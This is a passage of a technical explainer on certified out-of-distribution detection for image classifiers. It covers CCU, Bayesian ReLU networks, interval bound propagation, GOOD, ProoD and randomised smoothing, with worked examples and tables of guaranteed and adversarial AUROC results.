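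Meinke and Hein also state a distance beyond which the confidence is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/K$, but the last term of their formula appears to lack a factor of $\sqrt2$. In the example, with a training point at the centre, the formula gives a distance of 2.63 for a maximum confidence of 11%. The confidence can still be 22% at that distance and falls to 11% only at 3.72. This does not affect the result that the confidence approaches $1/K$ as the distance grows.

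### A certificate for balls around noise

The same densities give a bound for every input within a radius $R$ of a chosen point $x_0$. If a curve's centre is at distance $D$ from $x_0$, every point in the ball is between $D-R$ and $D+R$ from that centre (or between 0 and $D+R$ if the centre is inside the ball). Using the shortest distances for $\hat p_{in}$ and the longest for $\hat p_{out}$ gives a number $b$ that the density ratio can't exceed, and so

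$$\max_{d(x,x_0)\le R}\hat p(y\mid x) \le \frac1K\cdot\frac{1+Kb/\lambda}{1+b/\lambda}.$$

The bound can be loose, because no single point is both as close as possible to the in-distribution centres and as far as possible from the other centres. In the example above with $x_0 = 6$, the bound is 10.3% for $R = 1$, which is nearly ideal. For $R = 2$ it is 70%, although the true maximum is 10.4%.

Meinke and Hein tested the certificate on 200 images of uniform noise, in which each pixel value is an independent random number between 0 and 1. They computed the largest ball around each image on which CCU's confidence is provably at most $1.1/K$, or 11% for CIFAR-10. They then searched these balls for images on which each detector was confident, using 500 steps and 50 random starts.

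One rival was adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), by Hein and colleagues. During training, it searches near each training outlier for an altered copy to which the network assigns high confidence, and penalises the network for that confidence. The following results use CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution.

| Detector | Classification error | AUROC against attacked noise | AUROC against unaltered CIFAR-100 |
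|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 5.6% | 0.0% | 87.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 4.7% | 0.0% | 95.3% |
| ACET | 6.1% | 99.9% | 86.9% |
| CCU | 5.8% | 100.0% | 94.2% |

The 100% for CCU was measured under attack. The guaranteed AUROC is 94.7%, because CCU also gave 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images a confidence below 11%. Flagging every image with a confidence of 11% or less would therefore provably catch every image in the certified balls, but it would also wrongly flag about 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

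The comparison favours CCU, since its own certificate determined the size and shape of the balls. Meinke and Hein also trained a version of ACET on uniform noise with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value. Its AUROC in this test was only 35.9%, which they explain by the small overlap between those changes and CCU's balls. None of the balls contained a training or test image, so the certificate didn't force low confidence on any of those images.

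### Averaging over many networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights and averages its predictions over that distribution. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) studied such networks with two classes and normally distributed weights.

Suppose that, far out on a ray, the difference between the logits grows at an uncertain rate with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. At distance α its mean is $\alpha m$ and its standard deviation is $\alpha s$, ignoring constants. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, a standard approximation of the average confidence is

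$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,|m|}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\alpha^2 s^2}}\right)\;\longrightarrow\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{|m|}{s\sqrt{\pi/8}}\right)\quad\text{as }\alpha\to\infty.$$

Far from the training data, almost every network assigns nearly 100% confidence to one class, so the average confidence is roughly the share of networks that agree on the class. With $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.2$, the limit is 83%. With $s = 0.05$, it is 99.8%, which is too high to be useful for detection.

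Kristiadi and colleagues prove that randomness in the last layer alone keeps the limit below 100%. If the last layer's weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the limit is at most $\sigma\big(\|\mu\|/\sqrt{(\pi/8)\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}\big)$, where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. This is weaker than CCU's limit of $1/K$, and the proof relies on the approximation and covers only two classes. But it requires no density model, and the distribution over weights can be added to a trained network without moving the boundary between the classes.

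The user still has to choose how widely the weights vary. More variation also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, so Kristiadi and colleagues used familiar images and uniform noise to choose a compromise.

The experiments also included ten-class networks, tested on noise images multiplied by 2,000. For CIFAR-10, treating only the last layer as random reduced average confidence on the noise from 98.7% to 17.4%. For handwritten digits, the same method left average confidence at 99.9%, with an AUROC of 9.6% for separating digits from noise. Treating all layers as random reduced the confidence to 55.6% and raised the AUROC to 97.3%. With more than two classes, treating only the last layer as random is therefore not always enough to prevent overconfidence far from the training data.

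The limit stays above $1/K$ because the mean and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to α. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same researchers, adds a random function equivalent to infinitely many ReLU units spread across the input space. Its variance grows with $\alpha^3$ instead of $\alpha^2$, so the ratio inside σ shrinks like $1/\sqrt\alpha$ and the confidence tends to $1/K$ for any number of classes. The added variance is negligible near the training data, so it preserves the network's behaviour there.

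A network with fixed weights can avoid the problem too. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that, for ReLU networks, this class dominates the original ones far from the data.

### Why this says little about similar distributions

Because pixel values are bounded, a ray from the origin soon leaves the set of valid images. Hein and colleagues had to multiply uniform noise by a median factor of 8.1 before an ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence. Most such inputs contain impossible pixel values, so a simple range check would flag them without a formal guarantee. The guarantees matter more for data with no natural limits, such as readings from a sensor that may break.

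Overconfidence also occurs inside the cube of valid images. When Hein and colleagues moved the multiplied noise back to the nearest valid image, the network was more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images. Training with ACET reduced this share to 3.4%, although the theorem still applies to the ACET-trained network outside the cube. In their tests, ACET didn't help with similar photographs, as its AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 85.2%, compared with 85.6% for ordinary training.

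CCU's densities also apply inside the cube, but they are too coarse to separate similar images. If the earlier example is extended to the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, familiar inputs lie about 55 from the centre, and the density ratio at distance $r$ is $2^{3072}e^{-3r^2/8}$. This ratio is about $e^{20}$ at $r = 75$ and $e^{-37}$ at $r = 76$. The correction therefore has almost no effect up to 75 and overrides the network from 76 on, so an outlier at 60 gets whatever confidence the network assigns.

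Real mixtures have many centres, but CCU's results suggest a similar limitation. It did slightly worse against unaltered CIFAR-100 images than outlier exposure, which has no density models.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested CCU's certificates against changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution, the guaranteed AUROC was 0% for every outlier set, including house numbers, CIFAR-100 and even uniform noise. An attack reduced the AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 93.0% to 23.3%, which showed that the detector was vulnerable in that case. The AUROC against uniform noise stayed at 100% under attack.

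Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the failure on noise to a mismatch between two ways of measuring change. CCU measures distance relative to how much the training images vary in each direction, so its balls are ellipsoids. Meinke and Hein's settings allow the longest axis to be 1,000 times the shortest. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 0.01 moves an image by 0.55. An ellipsoid that extends 0.55 along its shortest axis could extend 550 along its longest, although no two valid images are more than about 55 apart. A bound over such a large region can easily be useless, even if the network is safe against the small changes.

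The mismatch doesn't explain the failure on CIFAR-100, because CCU's bounds don't cover images that close to the training data, even when closeness is measured by CCU's own distance. A more accurate density might separate these images from the training data better, but Meinke and Hein chose bell curves because they saw no direct way to control more powerful generative models far from the data. ProoD, a later design by Meinke and colleagues, instead trains a network to separate familiar inputs from outliers, and still guarantees low confidence far from that data.

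## Can detection be certified against small changes to an input?

CCU can't certify an outlier as close to the training data as the chimpanzee photograph. To certify such an image, we need to bound the network's confidence over the whole perturbation ball, and we can't try every image in it. A limit of 0.01 lets each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10-sized image move up or down by as many as two of its 256 levels, which allows about $10^{2147}$ altered copies.

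Interval bound propagation gives a bound in a single pass through the network. Detectors trained with it have strong guarantees on some pairs of datasets, but between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the guaranteed AUROC is at most about 60%.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper limit. Gowal and co-authors used it in 2018 to train robust classifiers. For an input $x$ and changes of up to ε, the first limits are $\underline{x} = x-\varepsilon$ and $\overline{x} = x+\varepsilon$. If a layer computes $z = Wx + b$, its limits are

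$$\overline{z} = W_+\overline{x} + W_-\underline{x} + b, \qquad \underline{z} = W_+\underline{x} + W_-\overline{x} + b,$$

where $W_+$ keeps only the positive weights and $W_-$ only the negative ones. An output is largest when the inputs with positive weights are as high as possible and those with negative weights are as low as possible. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so we apply it to each limit separately and pass the results to the next layer.

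Suppose a network has two inputs, one hidden unit $h = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$ and one output $g = 1 - 5h$. Here $g$ is the logit for "in-distribution", so the in-distribution probability is $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$. An outlier sits at (0.6, 0.2), and an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1.

| Quantity | Unaltered | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
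| $x_2$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| $h$ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| $g$ | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| In-distribution probability | 26.9% | 11.9% | 50% |

Suppose a detector certifies that no small change to an input can raise its estimated probability of being in-distribution above 50%. A ten-class system can weight its classifier's prediction by this probability and give the remaining weight to a uniform prediction of 10% per class. Its confidence in any class is then at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, even if an attacker makes the classifier assign 100% to one class.

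The bound is exact here because the point (0.5, 0.3) reaches it. It becomes loose when two units depend on the same input. For example, we can add a second unit $h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - 0.5)$ and let the output be $1 - 5h + 5h_2$. IBP combines the lowest $h$, 0.2, with the highest $h_2$, also 0.2, and gets an upper limit of 1, or a probability of 73.1%. But no single input gives both values, because the first requires $x_1 = 0.5$ and the second requires $x_1 = 0.7$. The true maximum is still 0, or a probability of 50%.

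Such errors build up from layer to layer. For networks trained normally, with outlier exposure, or with ACET, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the average upper limit on the confidence was 100%, which guarantees nothing. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes certificates of this kind as sound but not complete. A successful certificate rules out any attack within the ball, but a failed one doesn't prove that the image is vulnerable.

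### Training a classifier to have low bounds

Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, GOOD (short for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), makes the bounds useful by training the network to keep them low. For each pair of classes $k$ and $l$, IBP gives an upper limit $u_{kl}$ on the difference between their logits, $f_k - f_l$, over the ball. The confidence then satisfies

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{Conf}(x') \le \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}, \qquad u_{kk}=0.$$

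With ten classes, the bound is 23% if the other limits are all 1, and 94% if they are all 5. To tighten the limits, the method subtracts one class's last-layer weights from the other's before it applies IBP to that layer, so anything the two logits have in common cancels.

Early in training the limits can be enormous. GOOD therefore takes the largest one, $m = \max_{k,l} u_{kl}$, and uses the loss

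$$\log\left(1+\frac{m^2}{2}\right)$$

for each training outlier. When $m$ is 1,000, the loss is only about 13, so it doesn't swamp the ordinary classification loss. When $m$ is small, the loss is close to $m^2/2$ and still rewards further improvement. Training starts with a small ε and a small weight on this loss and increases both gradually. If the full loss applied from the start, the network would collapse and give every image the same uniform prediction.

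The first version, GOOD100, applies the loss to all training outliers. This works badly for CIFAR-10 because the outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which still contains pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after the CIFAR images are removed. The model can guarantee low confidence on an unlabelled picture of a truck only by lowering its confidence on trucks in general.

Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore sorted the outliers in each training batch by their loss and enforced the bound only on the easiest ones. For the harder ones, they set ε = 0 in the same loss, which penalizes high confidence only on the unaltered image. GOOD80 enforces the bound on 80% of the outliers. The table shows how this percentage affects a CIFAR-10 detector tested on CIFAR-100 when each pixel value can change by up to 0.01.

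| Share of training outliers with an enforced bound | AUROC, unaltered outliers | Adversarial AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.9% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 90.3% | 32.4% | 11.8% |
| 40% | 89.6% | 38.2% | 24.8% |
| 60% | 88.6% | 42.6% | 34.9% |
| 80% (GOOD80) | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| 90% | 81.7% | 51.5% | 49.6% |
| 100% (GOOD100) | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

The guaranteed AUROC uses IBP's upper limit on confidence as each outlier's score, while the adversarial AUROC uses the highest confidence an attack found. The true worst-case AUROC lies between the two, apart from sampling error due to running the attacks on only 1,000 outliers per dataset.

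The guarantee weakens detection more than classification. GOOD80 classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, the same as an ordinary network with the same architecture, but its average confidence on CIFAR-10 images was 64.1%, compared with 95.1% for the ordinary network. Going from 80% to 100% of the outliers raised the guaranteed AUROC by 12 points but lowered the ordinary AUROC by nearly 16.

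GOOD100 did much better on some other pairs of datasets.

| Familiar inputs | Outliers | Largest change | AUROC, unaltered outliers | Adversarial AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | at least 99% | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| Handwritten digits | Pictures of clothing | 0.3 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
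| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

The result for letters shows that ordinary performance reveals little about the guarantee. The network was trained without letters, and its average confidence was 27.1% on letters and 98.4% on digits. But the average upper limit on its confidence for letters was 99.2%, so the guaranteed AUROC was only 3.3%. The attack greatly reduced the AUROC, to 53.8%. The worst case could lie anywhere between 3.3% and 53.8%, so we don't know how vulnerable the detector is.

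### What a guarantee below 50% means

A guaranteed AUROC of 42.3% means that, for 42.3% of pairs of a CIFAR-10 image and a CIFAR-100 image, no permitted change to the outlier can reverse the correct order. The certificate gives no information about the other pairs, so the figure doesn't imply that the detector ranks inputs worse than chance, as an ordinary AUROC of 42.3% would.

For example, suppose a detector has confidences of 90% and 60% on two familiar images, and its confidences on two outliers provably cannot exceed 70% and 50%. The familiar image is guaranteed to have the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the guaranteed AUROC is 75%. If the best attack raises the first outlier's confidence only to 55%, the adversarial AUROC is 100%.

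If ties count as half, a detector can guarantee an AUROC of 50% simply by giving every input the same score, since no attack can change that score. Bitterwolf and colleagues also defined a conservative AUROC that gives no credit for ties, under which this detector gets 0%. Their published figures are the same under both definitions because their networks' scores almost never tie.

A guaranteed AUROC below 50% can still be useful. Suppose 40% of outliers have upper limits below the score of every familiar image, and the rest have limits of 100%. The guaranteed AUROC is 40%, but with a suitable threshold the detector provably catches 40% of outliers with no false alarms. The guaranteed AUROC alone doesn't show whether the certified pairs are concentrated in this way or spread over many outliers with mediocre bounds.

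GOOD80's low guarantee on CIFAR-100 is more worrying because the detector itself is vulnerable. An attack reduced its AUROC to 48.2%, so a better method of calculating bounds could raise the guarantee by at most about six points.

### Low guarantees do not prove overlap

An adversary who can alter the outliers lowers the best performance any detector can achieve, but this doesn't explain all of the low guarantees. GOOD100 was tested on the same two distributions in both directions. With house numbers as the familiar inputs, it had a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% against CIFAR-10 photographs that an attacker could change by 0.03. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar inputs, the guarantee was 56.9%, even though the attacker could change the house numbers by only 0.01.

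We can turn the first network into a detector for the second task. The detector computes IBP's upper limit on the network's confidence within 0.03 of an input, and flags the input if this limit is high. For an unaltered CIFAR-10 photograph, the limit is the same as in the first test, and usually low. For an altered house number, the limit is at least the network's confidence in the original, because the original is within 0.03 of the altered image. (*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses the same idea to certify an input that may already have been altered.) The new detector therefore also has a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1%, for changes three times as large as those in the reversed test.

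This detector relies on a network trained on house numbers, which the user of a CIFAR-10 detector wouldn't know to collect. The gap between 56.9% and 98.1% therefore reflects the data available to the detector and how it was trained, rather than overlap between the distributions. We can't use the same argument for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because the guarantee isn't high whichever dataset is treated as in-distribution.

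### Separating the guarantee from the classifier

IBP works best on fairly shallow networks, which limits how well GOOD can classify. ProoD avoids this problem by using two networks. A small discriminator estimates the probability that an input is in-distribution, and an ordinary classifier of any size decides on the class. The system combines them as

$$p(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x,in)\,p(in\mid x) + \frac1K\,\big(1-p(in\mid x)\big).$$

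This is CCU's formula with a trained discriminator in place of the two density models. The classifier's probabilities can't exceed 1, so the confidence anywhere in the ball is at most

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} p(in\mid x') + \frac1K.$$

Only the discriminator needs a certificate, and it needs just one bound instead of one for every pair of classes. If $g$ is its logit and $\overline{g}$ is IBP's upper limit on that logit over the ball, the discriminator minimises

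$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{in}}\log\big(1+e^{-g(x)}\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{train\text{-}out}}\log\big(1+e^{\overline{g}(x)}\big).$$

Meinke and colleagues then kept the discriminator fixed and trained the classifier with outlier exposure on the combined prediction. One can also attach the discriminator to a classifier already in use. With CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this reduced the guaranteed AUROC only from 46.1% to 44.7%.

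The discriminator's loss gives equal weight to familiar inputs and worst-case outliers, so its probabilities tend to be low even for familiar images. To correct this, Meinke and colleagues added a constant Δ to the discriminator's logit before training the classifier, which multiplies the odds that an input is familiar by $e^\Delta$. For CIFAR-10 they used Δ = 3, which raises the odds by a factor of about 20, as if there were 20 familiar inputs for every outlier instead of one.

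The shift weakens the guarantee. In the example with one hidden unit, adding 3 raises the upper limit on the in-distribution probability from 50% to 95.3%, and the upper limit on the ten-class confidence from 55% to 95.7%. The discriminator still ranks inputs in the same order, but the combined system relies much more on the uncertified classifier. Meinke and colleagues chose Δ using held-out images from the training out-distribution. They took the value with the highest guarantee among those that beat outlier exposure on those images.

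### Low confidence far from the data as well

ProoD also has a guarantee far from the training data, which requires only that every weight in the discriminator's last layer is negative. As an input moves out along a ray, the output of each unit in the last hidden layer eventually becomes a linear function of the distance. These units are ReLUs, so their outputs can't fall below zero, and each one must either grow or stay constant. If at least one grows, its negative weight drives the logit to minus infinity. The in-distribution probability then tends to zero and the confidence tends to $1/K$.

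In the small network with $g = 1-5h$, scaling the input (0.6, 0.2) by α gives $h = 0.4\alpha$ and $g = 1-2\alpha$. At α = 5 the ten-class confidence is at most 10.01%. Scaling (0.2, 0.6) instead leaves the hidden unit off and the in-distribution probability at 73.1%. The theorem excludes such directions, in which no hidden unit grows. Meinke and colleagues ran 100 searches for directions in which the discriminator's probability would stay high, and the probability fell to zero in every search. Even if such a direction exists, the logit cannot exceed the last layer's constant term, so the confidence can't approach 100%.

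### What ProoD guarantees on real images

Meinke and colleagues tested changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value. For the two CIFAR datasets, they used OpenImages as the source of training outliers instead of 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators had withdrawn over offensive labels. They also used Restricted ImageNet, which contains high-resolution photographs of nine types of animals, with the rest of ImageNet as training outliers.

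| Familiar inputs and outliers | Detector | AUROC, unaltered outliers | Adversarial AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Discriminator alone | 62.9% | 57.8% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | ProoD | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | Discriminator alone | 72.6% | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 76.6% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
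| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Discriminator alone | 56.1% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Restricted ImageNet, flowers | ProoD | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet, flowers | Discriminator alone | 81.5% | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet, aircraft | ProoD | 99.8% | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| Restricted ImageNet, aircraft | Discriminator alone | 92.8% | 89.6% | 89.3% |

ProoD performs almost as well as outlier exposure on unaltered images. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.0%, about the same as with outlier exposure, while GOOD80 reached only 87.4% when trained on the same outliers. Outlier exposure detected unaltered CIFAR-100 images slightly better than ProoD, with an AUROC of 91.1%, but attacks reduced its AUROC to about 1%.

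The bounds are also tight. On the main outlier sets, no stronger attack could lower ProoD's adversarial AUROC by more than a further 1.4 points, so a more exact verification method would hardly raise the guarantees. The discriminator itself is weak, separating the distributions poorly even without an attack. Meinke and colleagues tried ten architectures, and the larger ones were no better.

Overlap alone doesn't explain this weakness. The CIFAR-10 discriminator had an AUROC of only 64.8% on new images from OpenImages, even though it was trained on other images from that source. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the same two sources, and it detected practically all of these images. The ordinary network may have relied on faint traces of resizing or compression, which an attacker could erase by changing each pixel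 value by 0.01. A certified discriminator can't rely on such traces. If they make up most of the difference between the two sources, the best possible detection performance under attack is much lower than the total variation distance suggests.

A closer training out-distribution helps slightly. When 80 Million Tiny Images was used in training, the discriminator's guarantee against CIFAR-100 rose from 57.1% to 61.0%. ProoD's AUROC on unaltered images rose to 96.0%, but its guarantee fell to 41.9%.

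The guarantees decline fairly slowly as the permitted change grows. At 8/255 per pixel value, about three times the limit used in training, ProoD's guarantee for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 39.2%.

### No useful guarantee at a fixed threshold

A working detector needs a fixed threshold, and Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no method at the time, including ProoD, could give a non-trivial bound on the adversarial error at such a threshold. The table shows what share of outliers the detectors missed at a 5% false alarm rate, and what share they might miss under attack according to the certificate. Flagging inputs at random at the same false alarm rate would miss 95% of outliers.

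| Familiar inputs and outliers | ProoD, unaltered | ProoD, guaranteed limit | Discriminator alone, unaltered | Discriminator alone, guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 48.0% | 99.9% | 83.9% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 9.1% | 100.0% | 76.9% | 84.9% |
| Restricted ImageNet, flowers | 18.5% | 100.0% | 59.2% | 65.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet, aircraft | 0.5% | 100.0% | 51.0% | 67.8% |

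The combined system does so badly because the threshold has to be low enough to accept most familiar images, including some that the classifier is unsure about. Suppose the threshold is 60% confidence. To certify an outlier, we need $0.9\,p(in\mid x') + 0.1$ to stay below 0.6, so the in-distribution probability must stay below 55.6% throughout the ball. With a shift of 3, the discriminator's original probability must stay below 5.9%, which is true for hardly any outliers.

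The discriminator alone does slightly better than random flagging on CIFAR-100 and considerably better on flowers. A user could run it as a separate alarm, but at this threshold it would miss 83.9% of CIFAR-100 images even without an attacker.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) retested ProoD, again with changes of up to 0.01, and averaged the results over several outlier sets. For CIFAR-10, ProoD missed 5.5% of unaltered outliers and 86.5% under attack, and the guaranteed upper limit on the miss rate was still 100%.

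### Why the certificates protect only outliers

An attacker could also alter a familiar image so that the detector flags it. GOOD and ProoD leave this case out partly because protecting familiar inputs has so far reduced accuracy a lot. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that IBP training for robust classification gave an accuracy of 85.2% on house numbers with changes of up to 0.01, while GOOD100 reached 96.3% with protection up to 0.03 around outliers. A classifier has to make different predictions on either side of the boundary between cats and dogs, so it is hard to keep its prediction constant around every cat, whereas around an outlier it only needs to keep its confidence low.

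Meinke and colleagues add a conceptual reason. An image of a chimpanzee still shows a chimpanzee after an invisible change, so the detector should still flag it. A photograph of a dog with added camera noise is still familiar, but P_in would hardly ever produce one with a carefully computed pattern of pixel changes, so flagging that image is arguably correct.

This is reasonable if the worst outcome is that the system accepts something it shouldn't. An attacker who wants to shut the system down with false alarms can exploit the gap. Stoica and colleagues tested both kinds of attack and found that some earlier detectors that alter the input before scoring it, such as ODIN and PRO, resist one kind but not the other. Their own detector, ROSS, lowers an input's score if small random changes make the score fluctuate, and it held up better against both kinds of attack. They tested it with attacks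 but did not prove a bound.

Suppose a detector's score is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most the distance the input moves. If only outliers can move, by up to ε, a correctly ordered pair of one familiar input and one outlier provably stays in order when their scores differ by more than ε. If familiar inputs can also move by up to ε, the scores must differ by more than 2ε. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) uses this argument to calculate a certified AUROC from the scores of unaltered inputs.

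The score $-x$, which is the best score for separating the normal distributions N(0,1) and N(0.5,1), has this property. With ε = 0.2, its AUROC is 0.584 if only the outliers move and 0.528 if both groups move.

ProoD can also work with a classifier that is robust on familiar inputs. Meinke and colleagues attached the discriminator to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 87.4% accuracy that had been trained on adversarially altered images. The adversarial AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 75.6%, far higher than for ordinary ProoD, but the guaranteed AUROC was only 14.3%. Most of the robustness to adversarial changes came from the classifier and was not certified.

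### How uncertified defences fared under attack

The main alternative to certification is adversarial training on outliers, as in ACET and a later method, ATOM. In GOOD's experiments, ACET had an adversarial AUROC of 74.5% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, much higher than that of any version of GOOD. If that figure were reliable, a user might prefer ACET.

But these defences are unusually hard to test. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the confidence rises fastest. Training on outliers tends to make the confidence flat around them, and where it is completely flat, the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Meinke and colleagues therefore started each attack from several points, including a lower-contrast copy of the image, and added an attack that doesn't use gradients.

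Published versions of ATOM had almost no robustness even to changes of 0.01, although the method had been claimed to be nearly perfectly robust to changes of 8/255 (about 0.03). One published ACET network also failed, while another kept an AUROC above 80% on CIFAR-100. Results were just as inconsistent after retraining. One ATOM network for CIFAR-100 resisted the attacks well, but its accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 77.4% for an ordinary network.

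These results do not show that every uncertified defence fails. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) concludes that certified detectors could not yet compete with adversarially trained ones against perturbations of up to 8/255. But that comparison uses a proved bound for the certified detectors and results under particular attacks for the adversarially trained ones. ATOM also looked excellent in its first published results, but not when it was later tested with stronger attacks.

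Researchers can also verify a network after adversarial training. According to Meinke and colleagues, Berrada and co-authors did this for ACET networks in 2021, using much more precise verification methods than IBP. Their guarantees were still significantly weaker than GOOD's, which suggests that training a network for verification matters more than the precision of the verifier.

### Certified results since ProoD

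No known certified result from 2024 to 2026 clearly beats these guarantees for small per-pixel changes to outliers, though one may exist. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) presents GOOD and ProoD as the certified methods in this area and notes that other defences against altered outliers lack formal guarantees.

Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound are a possible alternative to IBP. The bound limits how fast the output can change, so there is no need to track an interval through every layer. These networks also need suitable training. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on them, points out that their certificates are correct but cover a radius close to zero unless the loss rewards large margins between classes.

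Another obstacle is that most of these networks bound changes in Euclidean distance, and tiny changes to thousands of pixel values add up to a much larger distance. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) certifies the detection of altered inputs to a classifier, which is a different task from detecting outliers. Its method had a much higher false alarm rate with a limit on the change to each pixel value than with a limit on Euclidean distance.

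Some recent certificates hold under attack because they bound the false alarm rate instead. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), an attacker moved each outlier's features up to 90% of the way towards the nearest familiar example, a far larger change than the ones in this section. The detector's false alarm rate never rose, as its certificate guaranteed, but its detection rate fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

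## Can large pretrained models be certified?

Interval bound propagation gives useful bounds only for networks trained to keep those bounds low, which excludes almost every large pretrained model. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs. It runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and proves a bound on the average result. The bound applies only to that average, so the model's own score for the input remains uncertified.

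### Averaging a score over noise

Let $h$ be any score between 0 and 1, such as a network's confidence. The smoothed score is

$$H(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[h(x+\delta)\big],$$

where δ adds an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. If $H(x) = p$, then every $x'$ within a Euclidean distance $r$ of $x$ satisfies

$$H(x') \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

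If an outlier has a smoothed score of 0.3 and an attacker can move it by $r = \sigma$, the bound is $\Phi(-0.524 + 1) = 0.68$.

The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson result on likelihood ratios. We can treat $h$ as a test for distinguishing noisy copies of $x'$ from noisy copies of $x$, which flags a copy $z$ with probability $h(z)$. Its false alarm rate is $H(x)$ and its detection rate is $H(x')$. At a given false alarm rate, no test has a higher detection rate than one based on the likelihood ratio, which here depends only on how far $z$ lies along the line from $x$ to $x'$. The problem therefore reduces to distinguishing two bell curves whose means are $r/\sigma$ standard deviations apart. With $p$ = 5% and $r = 0.5\sigma$, the bound is 12.6%, the same as the best detection rate for N(0,1) and N(0.5,1).

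The noise has to be strong to protect against changes to every pixel. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 moves the image a distance of 0.55. When σ = 0.12, that is 4.6 standard deviations, and a smoothed score of 0.3 could rise as high as 0.99998. Lowering this bound to 0.68 requires σ = 0.55, which hides most of the picture.

The bound is exact only when each noisy copy scores either 0 or 1. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, certified much larger radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by using the whole distribution of scores instead of the average alone. One way to do this is to apply the bound to the share of copies that score above each level $s$, and then add up the results:

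$$H(x') \le \int_0^1 \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\Pr[h(x+\delta) > s]\big) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) ds.$$

Suppose the average is again 0.3 and $r = \sigma$. If the copies' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, the bound falls from 0.68 to 0.46. If every copy scores exactly 0.3, the bound falls to 0.3. Kumar and colleagues use this argument to certify that confidence stays above a threshold, but it also works for certifying that confidence stays below a threshold, which is what an outlier detector needs.

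### How many model calls a certificate takes

Nobody can compute $H(x)$ exactly for a large network, so the certificate estimates it from $n$ noisy copies of $x$ and allows for sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average exceeds the sample average by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$ with probability at most α. For a sample average of 0.3, $r = \sigma$ and α = 0.001, the bounds are as follows.

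| Noisy copies | Upper limit on the true average | Bound after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
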